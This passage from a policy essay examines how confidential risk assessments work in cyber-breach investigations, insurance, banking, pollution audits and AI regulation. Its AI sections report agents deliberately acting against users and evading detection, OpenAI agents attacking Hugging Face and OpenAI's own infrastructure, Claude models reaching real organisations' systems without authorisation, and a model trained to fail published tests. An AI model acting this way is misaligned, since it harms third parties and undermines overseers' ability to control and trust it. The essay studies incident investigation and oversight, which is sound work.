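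These practices respond to American rules of evidence. Someone who sues a company can usually demand its relevant documents before trial, with two important exceptions. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts who help the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit they reasonably expect. Neither exception covers ordinary business documents.

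A breach investigation serves both legal and business purposes, so courts look for signs of which came first. Lawyers arrange the investigation to produce the right signs, sometimes at the investigation's expense:

| What courts consider | What lawyers do | Possible cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who hired the investigators, and when | Bring in a new firm after the breach | The firm has to learn the client's network during an emergency |
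| Who directs the work | Join discussions of any substantive finding | Requests take longer, and short-lived evidence can disappear |
| Who sees the findings | Limit them to a few decision-makers | Technical staff miss most of the discussion |
| Whether the report includes business advice | Tell investigators to leave out recommendations | Staff have no written list of repairs |

These arrangements affect a large share of investigations. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

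### The Capital One ruling

In 2019 an intruder stole the personal data of 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The day after discovering the theft, the bank retained the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant wrote a report with a timeline, an analysis of which defences had failed and a list of repairs. Debevoise received it first, then shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and some technical employees.

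Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report. The court decided that business needs had driven the work, because the bank hadn't shown that Mandiant would have written a very different report without the prospect of a lawsuit. It stressed that the bank had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and that technical and management staff had received the report.

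Both facts would normally help a company recover, because investigators who know the network can start sooner and technical staff need the findings to make repairs. But lawyers concluded from the ruling that they should hire unfamiliar investigators, show the findings to fewer people and, above all, avoid written reports. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and that at least 75% did not afterwards. Another had told investigators not to write reports and had received none since the ruling. These are individual recollections. Other courts had ordered companies to hand over similar reports before 2020, so the ruling probably accelerated an existing trend.

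The ruling gave one group of customers a detailed account of one breach. It also seems to have made such accounts rarer, so courts may not be able to solve the problem of secrecy by ordering disclosure.

### Missing reports and recommendations

None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the report would have to document all the client's mistakes.

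The reports that do exist probably overrepresent clients with good security. Several lawyers were less likely to ask for a report if the client's security had been very poor, and reports were more likely when an attack had succeeded despite good security. If a company publishes only its favourable assessments, a regulator or a new head of security might still find the others in its files, but they cannot find a report that was never written. A register of commissioned assessments would show that an investigation had taken place, but could not recover what the investigators learned.

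Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write. One former investigator recalled negotiating over wording for two or three days, with lawyers objecting to a statement that a particular server was vulnerable. Recommendations worry lawyers even more. If an investigator recommends nine repairs, the client makes three, and one of the other six would have prevented the next attack, the list could help prove that the client was negligent.

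Many lawyers therefore pass on recommendations orally or in memos of their own. Investigators compared this to a game of telephone, because lawyers often made mistakes or left things out. Some advice is impractical to give aloud, and one investigator gave the example of 7,000 internet addresses to block or allow. The employees who heard the advice may leave, and those who remain can't show senior managers an outside expert's recommendation when they ask for money to carry it out.

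Legal risk seems to distort tests done before a breach much less than those done after one. Courts rarely protect routine security audits from disclosure. For example, a court rejected the health insurer Premera Blue Cross's claim of privilege over its audits from 2013 and 2014. Most of the people interviewed thought companies would test their systems anyway, because preventing an attack was worth the legal risk. But some lawyers toned the results down, and one told a security firm to leave an alarming assessment in draft. Customers who rely on a summary of such a test may see findings that were softened twice, first in the report and again in the summary.

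### What insurers learn from claims

According to Schwarcz and colleagues, insurers virtually never receive written material from the investigators, even though they pay for many breaches and could use it to learn which defences work. Most get a phone call in which the lawyers answer factual questions. One broker described lawyers who presented slides but wouldn't let insurers copy or photograph them. Insurers accept this partly because they would also have to pay if a disclosed report helped the breached company's customers win a lawsuit.

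An insurer therefore knows what a breach cost but often has little idea why it happened. One underwriter, whose company had lost heavily to ransomware in 2020, admitted that the company's new pricing model came from the underwriter's own understanding and "not from real data".

Even good claims records can be misleading. If 60 of 100 policyholders that suffered a breach lacked a certain safeguard, that suggests the safeguard helps only if fewer than 60% of all policyholders lacked it. An insurer can estimate that share from application forms, but it needs an investigator to find out whether the safeguard was working on the day of the attack.

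Different data sources also support different conclusions about what makes cyberattacks expensive. A 2022 study of claims by NetDiligence, a cyber-risk firm, found that business disruption from ransomware cost more than litigation. A 2021 study of insurers' prices, by Woods and two other researchers, found that cover for litigation cost more than cover for ransomware. Both could be right, because claims record past losses among insured companies, while prices reflect what insurers expect to pay and how much they can charge. An outsider without the underlying files would struggle to tell how much of the difference comes from the risk itself.

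Regulators with strong powers learn more than insurers do. One state insurance regulator could usually make insurers that had been breached share information by threatening their licences. Another official could usually arrange a call with the lawyers but rarely got a report, and said that most of the time nobody wrote one.

### The case for privilege

Lawyers reasonably defend these practices by arguing that people investigate more frankly when their words won't be used against them in court. One lawyer worried that without privilege, a candid assessment would become "a roadmap for plaintiffs". First impressions can also be wrong. In one case, the chief executive learned that attackers had compromised the IT director's computer and immediately concluded that they had got in through it, but timestamps later showed that the attack had started earlier. Lawyers also complained that security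 firms exaggerated problems to sell more services, so some of the lawyers' edits may make reports more accurate.

This is a good argument for protecting candid documents, but the current rules often discourage companies from writing them. Schwarcz and colleagues also think lawyers overstate the legal danger. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits reach the exchange of documents. Law firms that specialise in breaches have a commercial reason to emphasise privilege, since it is a large part of why clients call them first.

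The researchers propose a new privilege that would keep reports, recommendations and internal messages about the response to a breach out of lawsuits, even if the company shared them with insurers or regulators. In return, companies would have to disclose standard information about the breach, and perhaps preserve evidence such as server logs for plaintiffs. The privilege wouldn't cover tests done before a breach, because the interviews gave little reason to think that legal risk was stopping companies from testing.

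The payment card industry already requires something similar to the second half of this proposal. After a breach of card data, a certified investigator has to establish what happened and share the findings with the industry's standards council. After a breach in 2013, the retailer Target ran both this investigation and a separate one under its lawyers. The court protected the lawyers' investigation from disclosure, while Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain the card industry one. However, none of the lawyers in the study used two investigations simply to protect privilege, mainly because of the cost.

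### Pooled incident reports

Organisations could also learn from one another's failures by sending reports to a trusted body, which would remove identifying details and publish the patterns it finds. Under CIRCIA, an American law passed in 2022, operators of critical infrastructure can report cyber incidents to the Department of Homeland Security without giving up legal privilege. But the law does little to get this information to insurers or other companies, and the reports can't include findings that nobody recorded.

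METR pools incidents involving AI agents from public documents such as system cards, private reports from companies, and cheating in its own tests, according to its progress report (METR, 2026). For each incident, METR considers how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and what it did to avoid detection. The Decoder reports that METR's pilot study of four developers documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR states that the companies approved the release of private evidence but had no other editorial control over the public report.

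A shared set of questions makes incidents from different companies easier to compare, but the total number of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave. Estimating that also requires knowing how many agent runs the companies searched and roughly how well they searched them. Otherwise, a company that looks harder for incidents will appear to have more dangerous agents. Anonymity is also difficult because there are so few leading developers that a few technical details might identify the company.

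Anthropic's own search shows how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from other kinds of work. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, or about one per 120 million transcripts. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, mostly because Anthropic counted more transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely.

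### METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR has also begun to investigate individual incidents, starting with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working as a METR contractor, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's internal investigation, according to the extract reproduced by beSpacific (2026). METR reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. The limits on scope probably kept more from readers than the redactions did.

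The investigators had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. They couldn't run new tests on the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts because there were so many and time was short. They caught one AI-written summary that didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive. Breach investigators had complained of similar losses when lawyers summarised their findings, but METR's investigators could go back to the original transcript.

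The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, disclosed a fourth and announced that METR would investigate all four. In each case the model had been told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left it connected.

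The terms were much less restrictive than those METR had at OpenAI. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators. Any extension requires both sides to agree, so Anthropic could refuse one, but it said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

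In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic's staff were gathering material for it when they noticed a batch of transcripts that the company's first scan had missed. That batch contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Evidently, an outside investigator's request for records can be enough to improve them.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it thought the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had acted recklessly. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

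Because the first explanation was public, outsiders could see that it had changed and ask why, though a breach lawyer might see the change as a good reason not to publish preliminary findings. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the incident that concerned it most, so other researchers can check both explanations against the original record.

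## How regulators compare private assessments

Two AI companies can both tell a regulator that their risk is "low" and mean different things. One may have considered cyberattacks and the other biological weapons. They may also have estimated risk over different periods or for different versions of a model, assumed that different safeguards work, or used different thresholds for "low". A regulator can sometimes correct for these differences by reading both reports in full, but not from the conclusions alone.

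### Two "low" risks

Suppose Company A and Company B both define "low" as a probability below 1%. Both consider only cyberattacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage, and both report a probability of 0.8%. Company A estimated the risk over three months from only the model it sells, and assumed that the safeguards always work. Company B estimated the risk over a full year from every model it has, and allowed for safeguards that sometimes fail.

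The table converts Company A's estimate to Company B's terms, on the assumption that safeguard failures double the risk and unreleased models add two percentage points.

| What Company A's estimate covers | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Three months, released model, safeguards always work | 0.8% |
| The same, over a year | 3.2% |
| The same, with occasional safeguard failures | 6.3% |
| The same, with unreleased models | About 8% |

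Company A's risk is about ten times Company B's, although both reported the same label, threshold and number. If Company A had defined "low" as anything below 10%, it could have made all of these corrections and kept the label.

A regulator could notice the problem only if it knew the period, the models, the assumption about safeguards and the threshold. A company could usually disclose these without revealing how it trains its models. Publishing the 0.8% without them would only confuse more people.

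### What regulators and the public receive

As of December 2026, none of the main arrangements in the United States or the European Union gives companies a common scale for their risk estimates.

| Arrangement | What the regulator receives | What the public receives | Common format or scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The company's safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for new models | Neither |
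| EU Code of Practice | Full reports on each model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Common list of contents, no common scale |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Neither yet, but a new office can add requirements |
| US federal testing | Early access to participating companies' models | Some test results; the cyber threshold is classified | A classified cyber benchmark, but no scale for companies' own estimates |

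California's law applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, these companies must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and some other material, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must keep the unredacted version for five years.

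The law has different rules for models that a company uses internally. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office's annual public report, which starts in 2027, will cover safety incidents in anonymised form but doesn't have to mention the internal-use assessments.

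The office therefore has a confidential document that the public doesn't, but that document is only a summary. If Company A wrote "low" and left out the three-month period, the office might not know to ask about it. The legislature's findings call for "standardized" reporting, yet an analysis by the California State Assembly notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

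The EU's regulator gets much more information. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and most of the relevant developers have signed it. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, but it can't redact anything unless a national security law requires it to. The report has to explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that reasoning, and how the company ran and scored its tests.

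This would be enough to find most of the differences between Companies A and B, but the office would have to convert between their formats itself. The code lets a company express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format, so one company can report "moderate" and another a range of percentages. Each company also defines its own risk tiers, so a model in one company's second tier could be more dangerous than a model in another's third. The public may see little of this, because companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information.

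The code requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. These estimates could help with calibration. The AI Office receives them unredacted and could record them now and score them later, provided it also checked that no company had moved a tier boundary in the meantime.

New York's law copies much of California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets that office share the summaries with other government bodies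 and exempts the shared copies from public-records requests. It also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, so New York could introduce a standard form without passing another law.

The federal government, by contrast, tests models itself. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

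A presidential order in June added a classified benchmark for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a model meets a classified threshold, the government asks the developer for access up to 30 days before the first trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so the federation worries that no outside expert could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first.

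Such a benchmark could help the agencies compare models, but outsiders can't learn what the threshold means. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a lawsuit. In July, Whitford's *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (2026) found that technology companies shared policy groups' concern about the government's lack of transparency.

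### Giving every company the same case

Bank supervisors can compare banks' secret risk models without publishing them. Large banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against losses. Supervisors give every bank the same list of hypothetical investments to run through its model, then compare the results. Because the investments are identical, any difference comes from the models, the data behind them or the local rules.

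The differences can be large. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published the results for fifteen banks. Their capital requirements for the most diversified portfolio ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million, about two and a half times as much. Some of the spread arose because national supervisors had told certain banks to multiply their models' results by a larger number. The rules have changed since then, so these figures don't describe the models banks use now.

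A companion study of lending, also from 2013, found that 32 banks largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, the choice of risk model could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, though the effect was smaller for most banks. Companies A and B could likewise agree that one AI model was more dangerous than another but differ widely in the probabilities they assigned to each.

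The European Banking Authority now runs a similar exercise every year. National supervisors must investigate banks whose models give unusually low capital requirements, but EU law also bars them from pushing every bank towards one preferred method or causing "herd behaviour". This precaution is sensible because, if every bank copied the middle result, the spread would vanish without showing supervisors whether that result was right.

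AI regulators have begun to use common tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the federal testing centre, which had recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 leading models typically answered 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Scale kept the questions from developers. In July, NIST also announced a platform that grades models on data they haven't seen (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

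DualChem makes the models' chemistry scores comparable, but not the companies' risk estimates. A high score means a model is good at chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. To estimate the risk, a company also has to judge who might misuse the model, whether its safeguards would stop them, and what they could achieve without it. Two companies whose models have identical scores could judge these things very differently.

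A regulator could run a closer equivalent of the bank exercise by inventing an AI model. It could write a file describing the model's test scores, safeguards, users and past incidents, and ask every company how likely the model was to cause a given disaster within a year. If Company A answered 0.5% and Company B answered 2%, the regulator would know that Company A's method gives lower numbers, at least for that case. If the fourfold gap held across a dozen varied files, the regulator could treat a 1% estimate from Company A as roughly a 4% estimate from Company B.

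This wouldn't show which company was right, and a company could answer the imaginary cases more cautiously than it assessed its own models. The regulator could make this harder by basing some of the files on real models with the names removed. It would also have to change the files every year, since a company that recognised an old one could repeat the answer that pleased the regulator last time.

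### A right to challenge

American insurance regulators can question an individual private rating without making it public, but they need to know the reasons for the rating as well as the letter grade. Since 2022 the NAIC, the state regulators' association, has required insurers to file the rating agency's written rationale when a newly issued bond has a private letter rating.

The NAIC adopted the challenge procedure in late 2024 and planned to start it on 1 January 2026, although accounts of when it took effect differ. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, describe how it works:

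1. A regulator or one of the NAIC's analysts identifies a rating that looks unreasonable as a measure of investment risk.
2. A committee of analysts decides whether it agrees. If it doesn't, the challenge ends.
3. The analysts ask every insurer that holds the bond for information. Insurers have 45 days to respond and can get another 45.
4. The analysts do their own assessment, discuss it with the insurer and give the insurer a written summary. The insurer can bring in the bond's issuer or the rating agency.
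5. The committee decides on its own rating. It can ask to remove the agency's rating only if the two differ by at least three notches.
6. A group of state regulators hears both sides, deliberates in private and votes.

If the regulators remove the rating, the NAIC publishes an anonymised summary within 45 days. Insurers can appeal and can ask for the rating back in a later year. Sonnichsen and colleagues, who work for the NAIC, expect regulators to use the procedure only in the most egregious cases.

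The three-notch test protects insurers from disputes over small differences of opinion, but it also lets through errors that matter. Suppose an agency rates a bond BB+ and the NAIC's analysts consider it BB-. The gap is only two notches, so the agency's rating would stand, and the insurer's capital charge would be about half what the analysts' rating implies. If every private rating were two notches too generous, regulators could review them all individually without removing any. The average gap in the NAIC's withdrawn 2024 report was 2.74 notches, which is also below the threshold.

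Regulators therefore need a check on each agency's average as well as a procedure for individual ratings. Sonnichsen and colleagues report that the NAIC is developing such a check. When they wrote, an agency needed only federal recognition to qualify, which they describe as leaving regulators relying on the agencies "with no oversight". The last step of the procedure for individual ratings also has a loophole, because the insurer may still be able to use another agency's rating of the same bond, which it would have if it had shopped around.

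The EU's AI Office has the powers to run a similar procedure. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require companies to reduce risks, restrict or recall models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office prefers to start with technical discussions, which it had already held with developers for a year before it gained these powers.

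AI risk assessments have no common unit like the notch in credit ratings. If a company calls a risk "moderate" and a regulator thinks it is "high", neither can state how large the disagreement is until they define both words. The regulator could instead use the company's own tiers, for example by arguing that a model the company put in the second tier has reached the third. That would test whether the company had followed its own rules, but not whether those rules were too lenient.

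The office would also need enough experts to form its own view of each model. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, few enough for careful comparison. They still wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

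### Random assignment and back-checks in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether regulators could make private assessments more honest by changing who chose the assessors, who paid them and who checked their work. The state required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

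The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon afterwards, separate engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

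Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the repeated measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Firms that audited factories in both groups were more truthful where the new rules applied. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

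This is the strongest available evidence that a private assessment can become more accurate without becoming public, because the audit reports went to the regulator under both systems. Only the auditors' incentives and the chance of a back-check changed. The experiment tested most of these changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks.

AI companies currently choose their own assessors. OpenAI selected the four organisations in its November programme, and the EU code lets companies choose their outside evaluators but asks them to explain the choice. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified assessors, assign them at random and pay them from a fund that every large developer pays into. New York already divides the cost of administering its law among large developers, so extending that charge to assessments wouldn't require a completely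 new system. Assigning assessors this way would also help with a problem METR has described in its own work, because an assessor wouldn't need the company's goodwill to get its next assignment.

Assigning assessors at random would be harder for AI than for factory pollution. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure emissions, but AI assessors may not be able to stand in for one another, since an organisation that studies deception in AI models may know little about viruses. There are also only a handful of leading developers and few assessors in each field, so a company could often guess which assessor it would get.

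Back-checks would be easier to introduce, at least for test results. The EU code already requires companies to include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. If 10% of a test's outputs showed dangerous behaviour that the company's summary missed, five random samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one such output, and 30 would have a 96% chance. The office should draw the samples itself, since a company that selects them could leave out unfavourable ones.

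A second team could also repeat some tests on the model, but only if the company keeps the same version available, and companies often update or withdraw models within months. A back-check can confirm a test score or a count of incidents, but it cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe the way the engineers in Gujarat could measure smoke.

### The same questions for four companies

In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same questions about their best internal models, how they used and monitored AI, and how fast they were progressing. The pilot assessed whole companies instead of particular releases. Every company had to answer for the same four weeks and include models it hadn't released, which removes two of the differences between Companies A and B.

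One team read all four companies' answers and wrote all the private reports, so it could apply the same standard throughout. The companies could keep their private information out of the public report but couldn't veto the report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response, to improve accuracy or add information.

The pilot's other terms make the public version less useful for comparison. A company could leave the pilot without an announcement until it had approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew, perhaps because it disliked its private report. Companies could also redact their information or have METR report it without attribution. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it did not note the redaction of several details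 that supported its main claims.

METR acknowledges that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. The pilot's terms were probably necessary to get four competitors to take part voluntarily. METR wants later assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public receive, and it tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

A regulator with legal powers could adopt this design without its concessions. It could put the same questions to every large developer, refuse to let any of them withdraw, and rank their answers without publishing the ranking. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, partly because its work relies on good relations with them. A regulator wouldn't depend on their goodwill, and officials could use even a confidential ranking to decide which company to inspect first.

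### Reporting standards

Regulators can't compare two assessments if neither report explains its methods. Reporting standards list what a report must include but don't dictate its conclusions. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations, and wrote a three-page template. Developers use it to report what danger a test is meant to measure, how they ran and scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full abilities, how people performed on the same tasks, and how the results affected their decisions.

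Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for an international network of government AI testing bodies. The paper asks evaluators to report the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It also asks them to withhold questions that could help someone build a weapon, successful methods for getting past safeguards, and enough of the test items to stop developers from training on them.

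ISED would give the public enough detail to understand the results, while governments and other trusted bodies could get sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers might need to know about every flaw to fix them all. If evaluators can't share their questions, they should explain how they made and checked them. This would let a regulator compare two confidential tests without releasing either.

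The guidance also asks for margins of error in almost every case. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 1,250 questions to give an evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a real four-point difference. Giving both models the same questions would usually reduce that number, which is another advantage of common tests.

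Both documents are voluntary and deal mainly with tests, but the conclusions companies draw from tests are the hardest to compare. A developer could follow every recommendation and still rate a risk "low" without defining the term. ISED warns that very rigid rules could encourage gaming or hold back better methods, so a regulator shouldn't prescribe one way to estimate risk.

New York's new office could still prescribe how companies state their answers. It could ask each company for a probability or range for a few defined disasters over the next twelve months, covering all the company's models. Each company would answer once assuming its safeguards work as planned and once allowing for failures. Companies could use any method and attach any explanation. Company A would then have to report about 8% where it had reported 0.8%, or defend a lower figure to an official who could see Company B's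 answer to the same question.

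## Reasons for keeping assessments confidential

There are good reasons to keep parts of a risk assessment confidential, even after a regulator has read all of it. Publication can help an attacker, save a rival months of work, ruin a test, discourage people from speaking frankly, and lead assessors to copy one another. But these dangers come from particular parts of an assessment, and seldom from the headline estimate.

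### Details that could help an attacker

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an assessor may have to write down a plausible way of making one. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute's staff handle information about how to misuse AI systems, bring out their harmful abilities and remove their safeguards. It adds that this work might produce systems more dangerous than the originals. A company can repair a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so publishing a way around its safeguards could do permanent harm.

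The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold dangerous test items, transcripts of successful attacks and the parts of the method that explain how to repeat those attacks. The risk estimate is much less useful to an attacker. Someone who reads that a model gives a novice a 2% chance of making a working pathogen doesn't learn how to make one, though they might get an idea of which company's model to try first.

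### Secrets that could speed up rivals

AI companies have a commercial interest in secrecy, but there is also a safety argument for it. If a report helps competitors build more capable models sooner, everyone has less time to learn how to control them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's acceleration assessment.

Suppose a rival knows of ten promising training methods, only one of which works, and each costs $20 million to test. Testing them in random order until it found the right one would cost the rival $110 million on average. A report that named the method would cut this to $20 million. A report that gave only the method's speed-up would save the rival very little, although it might persuade the rival that the search was worth paying for.

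The argument therefore supports withholding evidence about how a company trains its models, and any part of the assessor's method that reveals this. The argument weakens as rivals make the same discoveries themselves, so a company could agree to release most of the material after a year or two.

### Expert access without publication

Experts can examine confidential evidence on the public's behalf. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency can't replace this, because companies rarely explain in public the exact conditions of a test, whether its results would hold elsewhere, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. An auditor who can interview staff and read training records can look into all of these. They suggest that only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or that auditors get an AI-written summary of it. Such summaries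 can leave out important information, as METR found at OpenAI.

Some audits go much deeper than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems that relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, as the best of current practice |
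| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller range of the company's systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

A published level would help readers of a redacted report, because "low risk" should reassure them less after an AAL-1 audit than after an AAL-2 audit. But outsiders still shouldn't rely on auditors alone, because until AAL-4 is feasible, no auditor can rule out that a company has misled them about something important. Published evidence gives former employees, researchers at rival companies and others a chance to notice if it has.

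Giving auditors access also creates security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied these risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. Their paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, draws on three workshops and 39 experts. An auditor, or someone who hacks an auditor, might steal a model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. The auditor might also expose confidential material by accident, lose control of its login details, or still have access after the work ends. The two attacks on METR in the spring of 2026 involved problems like these.

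The researchers rate these risks separately for six kinds of access, which range from sending a model questions to working with its internals, training data or computing infrastructure. They recommend matching the precautions to the access. For example, an evaluator would get only the access the task requires, and that access would end on a set date. The AI Security Institute lists the people in each of its access groups by name, and uses code names for the main AI companies and for each test of an unreleased model. Hurel and colleagues warn that without shared precautions, developers restrict access and evaluators can't do their work properly.

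These risks come mostly from letting people into a company's systems, so they are a poor reason to withhold a finished report's conclusion. They justify limiting who sees the evidence, though. If each reader of a confidential file had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 6% with six readers and 45% with 60.

### Tests that stop working

Publishing a test can make it useless. Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a 500-question chemistry test. If 100 of the questions get into its training data and it memorises the answers, its score rises to 60%, although it is no better at chemistry. A developer could also train a model to fail the published questions, which would make the model look safer.

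Assessors often most need to keep details of their tests from the company they are assessing. Running a test through a company's servers can reveal the questions, so the AI Security Institute wants companies to guarantee that they won't log the questions. The institute is also trying to work out how much to tell companies about a result so that they can trust it and fix the problem, without revealing its full testing method.

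This argument justifies keeping test items confidential, along with the parts of the method that a developer could train against. It doesn't apply to the scores, or to questions the assessor has stopped using, unless those questions are dangerous in themselves. An assessor can publish the scores and the safe retired questions, along with a few sample questions from the current test, so that other experts can judge whether the test measures anything useful.

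### Candour

The breach lawyers argue for legal privilege on the grounds that people speak more frankly in confidence, and the same argument applies to AI companies. An engineer might tell an assessor in private that a safety test was rushed, but wouldn't want the remark to appear in a public report. If engineers expected assessors to quote them, the assessors might hear only what the company's lawyers had approved.

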